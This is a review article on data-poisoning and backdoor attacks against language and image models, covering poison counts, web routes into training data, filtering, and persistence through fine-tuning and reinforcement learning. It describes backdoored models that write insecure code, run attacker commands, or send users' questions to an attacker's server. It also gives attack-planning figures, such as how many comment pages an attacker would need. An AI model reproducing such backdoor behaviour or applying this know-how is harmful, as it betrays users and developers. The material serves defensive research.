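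Longer training did not explain the result. When the student trained on only the 5,000 poisoned lists for the same number of steps, it still didn't answer in German, and training it on 20 times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, produced German at most 4% of the time. The clean data also had to resemble the poison. General instructions and answers had no effect when used in place of the clean number lists, and the backdoor disappeared when the researchers removed the names from all the prompts.

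Clarke and colleagues also kept the total at 30,000 lists and varied the share that was poisoned. The share of German answers was zero with no poison, peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and was zero again when all of them were. Adding clean data helped the attack only up to a point. Once the poison rate was so low that the average batch held less than one poisoned example, more clean data weakened the effect. The attack also needed a minimum number of poisoned lists, about 500 for Qwen3-8B with 100,000 clean lists and a few thousand for Gemma-3-4b in a dataset of 30,000.

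The effect also appears with data other than number lists. In another experiment, the poison was 600 answers with old-fashioned bird names, again for users with a particular first name. Trained on those alone, Qwen3-8B wrote like someone from the 19th century in 8.1% of its answers to users with that name. Adding 20,000 modern bird names for other users raised the share to 71.9%. A small image classifier trained on 500 marked and mislabelled digits applied the false label to 9.8% of marked digits of other kinds. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the mark raised that share to 60.5%.

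### Why clean data can strengthen a backdoor

In the poisoned lists, the first name and the number task always appear together. These lists alone don't show which of the two goes with the German-speaking teacher, and training on them tends to attach the trait to the task, the more prominent feature. The task is absent from ordinary conversation, so the model answers in English there. The clean lists show the same task without the name or the trait. Adding them favors attaching the trait to the name, which does occur in ordinary conversation.

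Clarke and colleagues put this into a simple regression model. The predicted strength of the backdoor, L, ranges from 0 to 1:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c the number of clean ones. The similarity q is 1 if the clean examples are of the same kind as the poisoned ones and 0 if they are unrelated. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists attaching the trait to the task and to the trigger. The researchers chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With q = 1, the formula gives:

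| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Predicted strength |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.63 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.76 |
| 500 | 100,000 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 0.06 |

The first 5,000 clean examples provide most of the benefit to the attack, and no amount of clean data can make up for too few poisoned examples. The formula can't explain why clean data weakens the attack at very low poison rates, because under it more clean data never weakens the attack. It also can't explain why Gemma-3-4b learned the backdoor without clean data once it had 50,000 poisoned lists. The language-model experiments covered only fine-tuning on two fairly small models, so nobody knows yet whether clean data also helps the attack in pretraining.

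### Reconciling count and proportion

The three sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because the attacks had different goals and the researchers added different kinds of clean data.

| Experiment | Trigger | What the added clean data contains | Effect of adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, gibberish | Yes | Ordinary text without the trigger | Almost none |
| Draganov and colleagues, fondness | No | Neutral answers to similar prompts | Weakens the poison |
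| Clarke and colleagues, number lists | Yes | The same task without the trigger | Strengthens the poison, then weakens it when the poison is very rare |

Training pushes a model to match what usually follows a given kind of text. In Draganov and colleagues' experiment on mixtures, nothing in a prompt shows whether the answer came from the fond teacher or the neutral one. If 40% of the answers carry a slight bias, the model matches them best by learning a bias about 40% as strong, whether that means 2,000 answers out of 5,000 or 4,000 out of 10,000. A trigger works like the botanical term in the spam example. Gibberish follows the trigger in all 250 poisoned documents, and no clean document shows anything else following it, so the model only has to see the pattern often enough to learn it.

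This also explains why Souly and colleagues didn't see clean data strengthen the poison. In pretraining, almost every document is ordinary text without the trigger, so the model had plenty of contrasting examples from the start. In the fine-tuning runs on harmful requests, the researchers paired each poisoned example with a harmful request that lacked the trigger and received a refusal. The number of contrasting examples therefore grew with the number of poisoned ones, and the clean data they varied separately was harmless material on other subjects.

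The minimum counts probably differ because some poison is much easier to learn from. A page of random tokens after a trigger is an obvious pattern, while a list of numbers from a German-speaking model carries only a faint statistical trace of its origin, so thousands of such lists might be necessary.

The weakening at very low rates is harder to reconcile. The largest model of Souly and colleagues was trained on only about one poisoned document per billion tokens, far less than one per batch, and the backdoor still worked. Perhaps the updates from other batches erase a faint pattern but not an obvious one. Clarke and colleagues cite a 2023 result that is also hard to reconcile, in which a backdoor meant to work on any request failed when less than about 5% of the preference data was poisoned. That attack had a trigger, so by this reasoning the proportion shouldn't have mattered. But Souly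 and colleagues point out that such studies didn't vary the mixture of clean and poisoned data, and at a fixed dataset size a minimum rate can't be distinguished from a minimum count.

A direct test would use the same poisoned answers with and without a trigger, and vary their number and their proportion of the training data independently. None of these studies did that. Until one does, the safest reading is that the number matters most when the poison ties a clear behaviour to a rare trigger, and the proportion matters most when clean examples contradict the poison. If so, growth in training data would protect models much better against attempts to shift their general opinions than against backdoors.

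### Damage to a model's general quality

An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything has the whole of the clean data working against the poison. Halder and colleagues measured this kind of damage by comparing the perplexity of a poisoned model on clean text with that of a matching clean model. With ε for the poison rate, they found that the relative increase roughly followed a power law:

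Δ = (perplexity of poisoned model / perplexity of clean model) − 1 ≈ C × ε^a

The models had between 135 million and 1.29 billion parameters, and the poison consisted of conversations in which the assistant replied with random characters or in French. The poison rates were higher than a backdoor needs. The exponent a was not a whole number, although standard theory predicts exactly 2.

The prediction of 2 comes from the shape of the loss near its lowest point. Take a model with a single parameter θ. The clean data wants θ = 0 and has the loss θ²/2, and the poison wants θ = 1 and has the loss (θ − 1)²/2. Training on a mixture with poison rate ε minimises

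(1 − ε) × θ²/2 + ε × (θ − 1)²/2

and the minimum is at θ = ε. The poison has moved the parameter by an amount proportional to its rate. But the clean loss is flat at its lowest point, so a small move costs very little, and the loss on clean data rises by only ε²/2. With 1% poison, that is 0.00005. Halder and colleagues proved that the same holds for any number of parameters, as long as the loss is smooth and has a proper lowest point. A fractional exponent therefore means that one of these conditions fails.

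Their explanation is that language data is heavy-tailed, so rare examples can have an extreme influence. In their solvable model, the chance that an example's influence exceeds t is t^(−q). With q = 2, one example in 100 exceeds 10 and one in 10,000 exceeds 100. A learner that gave such examples full weight would learn the most from clean data but would also be very vulnerable to extreme poison, so the learner in the model caps each example's influence at some level τ. Lowering the cap limits the harm from poison but loses information from rare clean examples. The best cap depends on how much poison there is, and this dependence produces the fractional exponent.

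The size of the exponent depends on how much clean data the learner has for each thing it must learn. If data is plentiful, every feature that the model has to learn receives many clean examples and a small share of poison. The cap causes an error proportional to τ^(−(q−1)), and the poison causes one proportional to ετ. The two balance when τ is proportional to ε^(−1/q). The damage is the square of the remaining error, which gives

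damage ∝ ε^(2 − 2/q)

For q = 2 the exponent is 1. As q grows and extreme examples become rarer, the exponent approaches the standard value of 2.

If data is scarce, each feature receives only a handful of clean examples. Most features then receive no poison at all, but where a poisoned example does land, there is too little clean data to outweigh it. The poison rate now determines how many features suffer, and each affected feature suffers badly. The damage from poison is proportional to ετ² and the damage from the cap to τ^(−q), and balancing these gives

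damage ∝ ε^(q/(q + 2))

For q = 2 the exponent is only 0.5. Simulations of the simplified model agreed with both formulas.

The exponent determines how much a developer gains by removing poison. Suppose poison raises a model's perplexity by 8%, and the developer then halves the poison rate.

| Exponent | Share of the damage that remains | New rise in perplexity | Reduction in poison needed to halve the damage |
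|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 2% | 1.4-fold |
| 1 | 50% | 4% | 2-fold |
| 0.5 | 71% | 5.7% | 4-fold |

With an exponent of 2, removing half the poisoned tokens cuts the harm to a quarter. With an exponent of 0.5, the developer would have to remove 15 of every 16 to achieve the same reduction.

The effect of dilution also depends on the exponent. If the clean data grows tenfold while the amount of poison stays the same, the damage falls to about 1% of its earlier level with an exponent of 2 and to 32% with an exponent of 0.5. Whatever the exponent, activists would need ten times as much poison to do the same damage as before, because the damage depends on the poison rate.

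Halder and colleagues also found that both C and the exponent increased with model size when each model had trained for a standard length of time. A higher C means more damage at high poison rates, while a higher exponent means that the damage shrinks faster as the rate falls. Poisoning can therefore harm a large model more than a small one at high rates but less at low rates. As an invented example, suppose that perplexity rises by 4% × ε in a small model and 6% × ε^1.5 in a large one, where ε is the poison rate in percent. At a poison rate of 1%, perplexity rises by 4% in the small model and 6% in the large one. At 0.1%, it rises by 0.4% in the small model and about 0.2% in the large one.

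If this pattern holds for much larger models, they would be more robust against the low poison rates that an outsider could realistically reach. That is a big extrapolation from models with at most 1.29 billion parameters. The fitted curves also shifted during training, so a model's sensitivity depends on how long it has trained as well as on its size. The exact theory covers only a simplified form of regression. To connect it to language models, Halder and colleagues hypothesize that stopping training after a limited time acts like the cap, because the model hasn't yet learned the patterns that take longest. They found some support for this in one model with 168 million parameters.

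## Whether poison survives data filtering and later training

In the experiments on model size, the researchers put the poison directly into the training data. An attacker who can only post on the web faces two further obstacles. First, the developer's crawler has to collect the page, and the page has to survive data curation (the extraction, filtering and deduplication done before training). Second, the planted behaviour has to survive the clean training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant or an agent.

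### From a web comment to the training set

Wikipedia is the best-known route for getting poison into pretraining data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, calculated that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of a pretraining dataset through Wikipedia alone. Earlier work had estimated that well-timed edits could get into at least 6.5% of the encyclopedia's archived copies, and Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the data for OLMo, an open language model. Datasets have since grown, and Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the dataset for a newer OLMo model, so the same edits would reach about 0.004% of its documents. The comparison is rough because the older share may count tokens rather than documents, but the share of data an attacker could poison through Wikipedia has clearly become much smaller.

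In July 2026 Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined a wider route, the comment sections under other people's web pages. Their method, HalfLife, estimates the chance that a planted comment ends up in a training set:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

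For the first factor, they looked for comment sections on 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies most open pretraining datasets. They found them on 3.4% of the pages. For the second, they replaced real comments in the archived copies with poisoned ones, averaging 37.5 words, and ran a standard program that strips out menus and other clutter. The comment was still there 71.9% of the time. For the third, they ran the pages through the filters for Dolma 3. Rule-based checks kept 28.8% of the pages, a language filter kept 40.4% of those, and a quality filter kept 47.1% of what remained, which leaves 5.5%. Multiplying the three factors gives

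0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13%. To get 250 poisoned documents into the training set, the number that was enough for the gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider that feasible with automated commenting software. They also point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than all of Wikipedia, though an attacker would have to try every page in the archive to reach that share.

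Most of the 190,000 attempts would fail because the page has no comment section. An attacker who skipped those pages would need to post about 6,300 comments.

### Why the estimate could be wrong

The 0.13% figure could be too high because not every page with comments accepts new ones from strangers. In a larger count of 372,883 pages with comment sections, Graf and colleagues found that only 23% had a form that worked without an account. If the attacker could use only those pages, the chance of inclusion would fall to about 0.03%, and placing 250 documents would take about 820,000 pages. For ethical reasons, the researchers posted comments only on their own test sites, so the estimate also doesn't account for spam filters, moderators or site owners who delete a comment before the crawler arrives.

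A 37.5-word comment also has only about 50 tokens, while the documents in the 250-document experiment averaged 1,680. Part of each document was ordinary text, so the difference in poisoned text is smaller than that. Still, nobody has shown that 250 comments would plant the same backdoor.

The estimate could be too low because it describes pages drawn at random. Attackers can choose where to post, and much of the loss comes from discarding pages in languages the developer doesn't want. Attacks may be easier against models for less widely used languages, where a given number of comments makes up a larger share of the available text. Developers also use different filters, and Graf and colleagues tested only one set.

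Better writing doesn't seem to help poisoned comments survive filtering. Pages with their original comments survived 7.2% of the time, close to the 5.5% for pages with poisoned ones. Graf and colleagues also had a language model revise comments over several rounds, with feedback on which versions had survived, but the survival rate did not rise significantly. The filters evaluate whole pages, so whether a comment survives depends mostly on the rest of the page.

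Some ways of getting poison into training data don't work at all. Advertisements also put an outsider's words on many websites at once, but the researchers found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl. This is because most slots stay empty until a browser runs the page's code, and the archive's crawler doesn't run it.

### What filters did to real poison

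In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested filtering on material that opponents of AI already serve to crawlers. They collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain, the activists' supply of faulty code and text. Three people checked a sample of 322 and found errors in 68%, such as invented facts and broken logic. The researchers then ran the responses, along with ordinary web pages and genuine technical documentation, through their own copies of the curation steps behind three public datasets.

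| Share that survived | C4 | FineWeb | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 50.8% | 13.0% | 0.1% |
| Unfiltered web pages | 15.3% | 8.7% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 55.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The same poison was about 500 times as likely to survive one set of filters as another, so HalfLife's 5.5% could be far off for other developers. Where little of the poison survived, the filters were reacting to the form of the text and not to its errors. DCLM's rules discard nearly everything, and FineWeb's removed genuine documentation even more often than false documentation.

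Poison Fountain's code passed filtering even more easily, surviving a public code-filtering procedure 93.6% of the time, compared with 95.0% for ordinary code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. The share of faulty documents stayed at about two-thirds after filtering. However, the dataset behind that procedure comes from code repositories, not web pages, so someone would first have to upload the faulty code to a repository.

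The study also traced one piece of such material into a released dataset. Nepenthes is a "tarpit", a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Common Crawl archived 53 pages from its developer's maze in the months of 2025 that FineWeb covers. Two of the four crawls involved had archived 36 of those pages. The researchers searched the part of FineWeb that draws on those two crawls, more than 443 million documents, and found one of the 36. Their copy of FineWeb's filters keeps 3.0% of such pages, so about one would be expected to survive. A single page can't confirm the method, but the result agrees with the simulation.

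Common Crawl has collected very little of this material. In the first six months of 2026, it stored 14 documents from Poison Fountain's own site and had no record of the one independent Poison Fountain site that the researchers checked. It also stored 495 different pages from the Nepenthes maze, of which about 15 would reach FineWeb at the 3.0% rate. The researchers did not train models on any of this material, so its effect on a model is unknown.

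### When the developer rewrites the data

Some developers have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before they train on it. To test how this affects poison, Graf and colleagues planted four kinds in web pages that had passed every filter, then used GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Kind of poison | What they looked for afterwards | Share of documents |
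|---|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | The trigger and the random characters | 1.2% |
| Repeating the instructions after a trigger | The repeated text | 1.0% |
| Answering harmful requests after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Answering harmful requests after a trigger | The harmful answer | 70.0% |
| Claiming that one thing is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

Rewriting removed almost all of the gibberish and most of the triggers. It kept about two-thirds of the planted claims because a faithful paraphrase preserves a text's claims, true or false. An attacker who needed 250 gibberish documents to survive rewriting would first have to get about 21,000 past the filters.

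Rewriting therefore works best against backdoors, where adding training data probably helps least, so a developer who does both protects against more kinds of attack than one who only adds data. But the triggers in this test were artificial strings that a paraphrase naturally drops. Graf and colleagues did not test triggers that occur in ordinary text, such as Hu and colleagues' file paths, and those might survive rewriting more often.

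### Early evidence on later training

Hubinger and colleagues drew attention to the second obstacle, later training, with *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They fine-tuned backdoors into language models and then gave the models safety training on clean data, which failed to remove the backdoors. One backdoor, which made a model write insecure code, survived reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. In one configuration, the model inserted slightly more security holes after this training, though the increase could have been chance.

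Zhang, Rando and colleagues argued that Hubinger and colleagues' backdoors were a poor stand-in for poisoned web data, because they were planted after pretraining and with a large amount of malicious data. They instead pretrained models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models on clean conversations and gave them preference training for helpfulness and safety. Their standard for persistence was lenient, counting any attack that still had a measurable effect compared with an unpoisoned model.

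Three of the four attacks persisted. In the first, a trigger made some models answer up to 100% of prompts with gibberish. A second trigger made models repeat their confidential instructions, and larger models revealed more than smaller ones. The third attack needed no trigger and made models favour chosen products or false facts in comparisons. The gibberish attack also persisted at a poison rate of 0.001%, or a million tokens.

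The fourth attack was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. After safety training, the poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones. One explanation is that safety training directly counters this behaviour, since it largely teaches models to refuse harmful requests, while nothing in it discourages gibberish after a rare string. But the trigger still often made the models produce incoherent text. Zhang, Rando and colleagues suspect that their models had too little training to learn such a complex behaviour in the first place. If so, a more capable model could learn it from the same poison, and safety training might then fail to remove it.

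*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) confirmed part of this by reproducing the gibberish and instruction-copying backdoors in a model of 1.5 billion parameters trained on 210 billion tokens, about twice as much text. The model was given no safety training, so the result supports the claim that such backdoors take hold in pretraining, but not the claim that they survive safety training.

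### Two opposite trends

Two studies from 2026 followed poison from pretraining into fine-tuned models of several sizes, and found opposite trends.

In Hu and colleagues' experiment, larger agents were easier to backdoor. After pretraining with 0.1% poison, the models went through three stages of clean training: fine-tuning on about 150,000 examples, preference training on about 9,400 comparisons and reinforcement learning on 200 tasks. The table shows the attack success rate for the file-path trigger through these stages. The rates are averages of three training runs and are counted over 32 attempts, except in the last column.

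| Parameters | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After all stages | Range across runs | One attempt, after all stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 50.9% |

Clean fine-tuning made the backdoor more visible. A model fresh from pretraining hasn't yet been trained to act as an agent, so it rarely issues any command in the right form. Fine-tuning trained it to issue commands correctly, and the planted command appeared along with the useful ones. The two later training stages had little further effect.

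Graf and colleagues planted preferences between rival companies, such as Boeing over Airbus, in models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to the answer that favoured the attacker's company than to the same answer with the names swapped. The table shows how many percentage points 0.1% poison added to that rate, compared with a clean model of the same size.

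| Parameters | Added after pretraining | Added after fine-tuning | Share of the effect that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Graf and colleagues found that their poison changed models of every size by about the same amount, but fine-tuning removed more of the effect from the larger ones. They wrote the poison in three styles, and the larger models lost more of the effect with each style.

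The trend is less clear at lower poison rates. At 0.001%, the effect after pretraining grew with model size, from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. After fine-tuning, between 1.5 and 4.2 points remained in the five models, with no consistent relation to size. The larger models still lost a greater share of the effect, but they started with more of it and ended up about as biased as the small ones.

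### How much 32 attempts matter

Counting an attack as successful if it works in any of 32 attempts is reasonable for judging the danger of a released model, but the resulting rate is much higher than the chance that a user is attacked on a given request. That chance was about one in two for the largest model and about one in 140 for the smallest.

If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in 32 would be

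1 − (1 − p)³²

With p = 10.9%, the single-attempt rate of the middle model, this gives about 98%, but the measured figure was 51.9%. Part of the gap arises because the three training runs differed so much, but successes must also have clustered on certain requests. Some requests set off the command repeatedly and others never did in 32 tries, so an attacker can't count on repetition alone.

The upward trend doesn't depend on this way of counting, since the single-attempt rates also rise steeply with size. The spread between runs is a more serious concern. The most vulnerable of the smallest models, at 30.6%, was easier to attack than the least vulnerable of the middle-sized ones, at 24.4%, even though runs of the same size differed only in their random starting conditions. Three runs per size are enough to show a convincing difference between the smallest and largest models, but not to establish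 the exact shape of the trend.

### Why the trends differ

The two studies differ in almost every respect that could matter.

| | Hu and colleagues | Graf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Planted behaviour | Run a command when a trigger appears | Favour one company over another, with no trigger |
| Measure | Level of success in the finished model | Share of the original effect that survives |
| Model sizes | 0.6 to 4 billion parameters | 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters |
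| Training tokens | 100 billion for every size | About 40 per parameter |
| Poisoned tokens at 0.1% | 100 million for every size | About 2.6 million to 52 million |
| Later training | Fine-tuning, preference training, reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning only |

Nearly all the change in Hu and colleagues' models came with fine-tuning, the one later stage that both studies include, so the number of later stages can't explain the disagreement. The amount of poison can't explain it either, because Graf and colleagues' largest model was trained on 20 times as many poisoned tokens as their smallest, which should have made the preference harder to remove.

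The planted behaviour is a more likely cause. Fine-tuning a model on commands trains the ability the backdoor relies on. Clean examples can also contradict a general preference for Boeing, but not a rule tied to a trigger they never contain. Larger models may also learn more from clean examples, just as they often learn more from poison. Neither study tested this explanation.

It also has to fit the results of Zhang, Rando and colleagues, who planted preferences that lasted through fine-tuning and preference training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, with no clear effect of model size. Their poison covered 100 comparisons, with 40 questions for each. Graf and colleagues used only 40 short texts per experiment, so their largest model must have been trained on each one about 26,000 times. A preference learned from so much repetition might be easier to remove than one learned from varied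 text. But Graf and colleagues' models had learned more than the exact wording, because the poison clearly affected their answers to new questions before fine-tuning.

The amount of clean data could also explain why success rates rose with model size. Hu and colleagues trained every model on 100 billion tokens, which is about 167 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 25 for the largest, so the small models had far more clean training for their size. In a few extra runs, the researchers kept the ratio at about 25 tokens per parameter and used 50,000 poisoned documents at each size, with a different trigger, a rare string of characters. The success rates from the smallest model to the largest were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, without the steady rise of the main experiment. Chance may explain much of this pattern, because these were single runs at low poison rates.

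The two studies' model sizes also overlap only between 0.6 and 1.3 billion parameters, where both found weak effects in the finished models. The results would be compatible if small models generally lose poison in fine-tuning and larger ones keep it, but Graf and colleagues' smallest models kept the most. Frontier models are far larger than any in these studies and go through much longer post-training. Many developers also add a stage of training on high-quality data between pretraining and fine-tuning, and Hu and colleagues note that nobody knows how this stage affects poison.

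### How much poison the agent backdoor took

In Hu and colleagues' main experiment, a poison rate of 0.1% came to roughly 500,000 documents. They added these directly to FineWeb after its filters had run, so a real attacker would need that many to survive curation. At HalfLife's success rate of 0.13%, the attacker would have to try about 370 million pages.

The backdoor nearly vanished with less poison. In one run of the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare-string trigger, the full dose produced the command on 20.0% of requests after all stages. The figure was 0.8% with 50,000 documents and 1.4% with 2,500, a difference probably due to chance. Hu and colleagues regard the 1.4% as evidence that the backdoor persists at a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, and the command did appear only with the trigger. But the 1.4% comes from a single run and is counted over 32 attempts, and the chance on any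 one attempt was about 1 in 1,400. To place 2,500 documents through comments, an attacker would still have to try about 1.9 million pages.

With 250 documents, the finished models did not run the command in any of five runs across the three sizes. This does not necessarily contradict the near-constant number that Souly and colleagues found. Hu and colleagues' documents were only about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contained about an eighth as much text as 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents. The behaviour was also harder to learn than producing gibberish, and the models had to keep it through three stages of clean training. Souly and colleagues suggest that enough clean training may remove some backdoors.

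How the attacker wrote the poison mattered even more than the size of the model. With the file-path trigger, the same poison rate and the largest model, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of requests when the documents were written one way and 3.2% when they were written another. Although the writing seems to matter little for getting a comment through the filters, it therefore seems to strongly affect what the model does months later, which is the stage an outside attacker finds hardest to test in advance.

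### When later training strengthens the poison

Reinforcement learning has become a larger part of post-training, so it matters whether this training removes backdoors that survive fine-tuning. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested this on agents that fix software. In the scenario they studied, the attacker supplies a finished model with a backdoor, so the attack is a form of model poisoning, and the developer trains the model further on clean data. They ran each model once on each of 100 inputs containing the trigger.

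| Parameters | As supplied | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, with no clear trend by model size, and reinforcement learning did not remove the rest. In a second test, with the trigger early in the task, the backdoor's success rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but the test used 100 inputs, so the rise could be chance.

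Much more of a backdoor's effect can survive if the attacker prepares for the developer's training. Zhan and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model further before handing it over, to make the backdoor stronger and reduce its conflict with ordinary training. The backdoor then worked on 74% of inputs after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning. The attacker needed full control of the model but no access to the developer's data.

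Reinforcement learning can also revive a backdoor that seems to be gone. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) poisoned the fine-tuning data of Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 to make the models send users' questions to an attacker's server. After fine-tuning, the models did this at most 0.2% of the time. The researchers then ran ordinary reinforcement learning on clean tasks. Because the server returned correct answers, the rare attempts that used it earned higher rewards, and training made the behavior more common. By the end, the models contacted the server on 40–98% of the training tasks and 13–30% of questions of a kind they had not trained on.

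The change can come late and suddenly. Qwen3-8B never contacted the server during the first 144 steps of reinforcement learning, but by step 300 it did so on nearly every training task. A developer who tested the model before or early in this stage would have seen nothing wrong.

Reinforcement learning did not strengthen Hu and colleagues' backdoor because running the attacker's command didn't improve the agent's score. To be strengthened, the poisoned behaviour has to make the model better at its training tasks, which rules out gibberish and most kinds of sabotage. Lai and colleagues' attack also requires a training environment that lets the model reach the internet, and a server that stays online throughout. It needs enough poison in the fine-tuning data as well. When the researchers lowered the poison rate there to 2%, the same reinforcement learning did not strengthen the behaviour. Reinforcement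 learning can reward only what a model sometimes tries, so poison from a few web pages would have to survive fine-tuning well enough that the model still sometimes tried the behaviour. Lai and colleagues did not test poison planted in pretraining.

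## Whether new architectures and training methods resist poisoning

Developers usually change how they train models to save money on labelling, process longer inputs or get better answers to hard problems, and rarely to defend against poisoning. But these changes alter what a model learns from its data, so they can make an old attack fail, give attackers a new opportunity, or both. An early example came around 2020, when image models began to learn well from unlabelled pictures.

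### Unlabelled images

Semi-supervised learning combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. The model predicts labels for the unlabelled examples and trains on its high-confidence predictions as if a person had supplied them. An attacker who poisons the unlabelled data can't attach false labels to it, but *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021) showed how to make the model produce them.

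Carlini inserted a series of images that gradually blended from a labelled picture, say of a bird, into the picture the attacker wanted the model to call a bird. The model learned the labelled picture first. It then guessed "bird" for the next image, which looked almost the same. Training on that guess made the model likely to guess "bird" for the following image too. In one training run, the model labelled the last picture a bird after about 80 passes through the data.

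The attack succeeded in seven of eight attempts against a method called FixMatch, using 40 labelled images from CIFAR-10 and poisoning 0.1% of the unlabelled set, or about 50 images. Across three methods and three datasets, it succeeded 67% of the time at that rate and 91% of the time at 0.5%. In these tests, the attacker knew one of the labelled images. An attacker who didn't would have to poison about 1% of the unlabelled set to succeed half the time.

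More accurate methods were easier to poison. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against the three newest methods, but rarely worked on four older ones that reached only about 60% accuracy. When Carlini made the newer methods less accurate by training smaller models for fewer steps, they became harder to poison. Carlini concluded that better training methods would probably make the problem worse. But training for fewer steps also gives a false label less time to spread, so accuracy may not be the cause.

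More labelled data often made the attack less successful. When the number of labels rose from 40 to 4,000, the attack on a method called MixMatch succeeded in one of eight attempts, down from five, though the attack on FixMatch still succeeded in seven. A model with more labels relies less on its own guesses, which the attack exploits. Carlini could also separate the poisoned images from the clean ones by tracking how the guesses changed as they spread during training.

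### Images with captions

A second method, called contrastive learning, used no labels. CLIP, the image model that later resisted some of the altered face photos, learned this way from pictures and captions collected from the web. One network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each caption. Training moves the two lists closer together if the picture and caption belong together and further apart if they don't.

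In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) paired a photograph with several captions that described something else. With three such pairs among 3 million, the model put the photograph in the attacker's chosen class, out of 1,000, in 40% of trials. With 15 pairs among 15 million, it did so in 20% of trials. The semi-supervised attack had needed a poison rate about a thousand times higher. A backdoor triggered by a small patch succeeded half the time with about 300 poisoned pictures among 3 million.

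Contrastive learning created one new obstacle for attackers. In ordinary classification, a false label directly trains the model to choose the wrong class, but contrastive training can match a picture to a false caption by changing how the model represents the caption, without changing how it represents the picture. Carlini and Terzis got around this by using varied captions, since changing the representation of one picture is easier than changing those of many captions. Otherwise they needed "no new technical ideas". The main opportunity for attackers was that nobody checked the captions.

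These experiments also gave an early sign of the near-constant poison count that Souly and colleagues found in language models four years later. With 300 poisoned pictures, the backdoor was about equally strong whether the dataset held 50,000 or 3 million pictures, but with 75, it weakened once the dataset grew beyond a million. Larger models were easier to poison. A model with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor, one with 5 million sometimes did, and one with 30 million always did. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) explores how to find such pictures by measuring how unusual each one is.

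### Comparing network designs

Semi-supervised and contrastive learning changed what the model learned from, while other changes affect the network itself. A convolutional network moves small filters across an image. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and combines information from all of them when processing each one. A state-space model processes the patches in order and keeps a running memory of the earlier ones.

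*Exploring Robustness of Visual State Space model against Backdoor Attacks* (Lee, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) tested the same attacks on all three designs. It also tested a fourth network, MambaOut, which has nearly the same building blocks as the paper's state-space model, Vim, but no running memory. The table gives the average attack success rate, with the accuracy of an unpoisoned network in brackets. The averages cover 11 attacks on CIFAR-10, 10 on traffic signs and 3 on ImageNet, at poison rates of up to 5%.

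| Network | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional (ResNet18) | 91.5% (94.9%) | 80.5% (97.2%) | 91.2% (69.8%) |
| Vision transformer (DeiT) | 62.3% (91.0%) | 63.4% (94.1%) | 95.7% (70.1%) |
| State-space (Vim) | 71.1% (86.2%) | 61.5% (91.3%) | 94.5% (77.3%) |
| Convolutional with gates (MambaOut) | 43.0% (83.5%) | 47.6% (89.3%) | 69.0% (78.8%) |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the running memory makes a network easier to poison because it helps the network link a trigger to a class. The first two datasets are weak evidence for this. On both, the most accurate network was the most vulnerable, and MambaOut was the least vulnerable but also the least accurate, so it may have resisted the poison only because it learned less overall.

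The ImageNet result is more convincing, since MambaOut was both the most accurate network and the hardest to poison. But the networks were already trained on clean images when the researchers fine-tuned them on poisoned ones, and the fine-tuning varied, with three passes through the poisoned data for Vim and ten for MambaOut. The extra passes should have given MambaOut more chances to learn the backdoor, so they probably don't explain its resistance, but other differences in training might.

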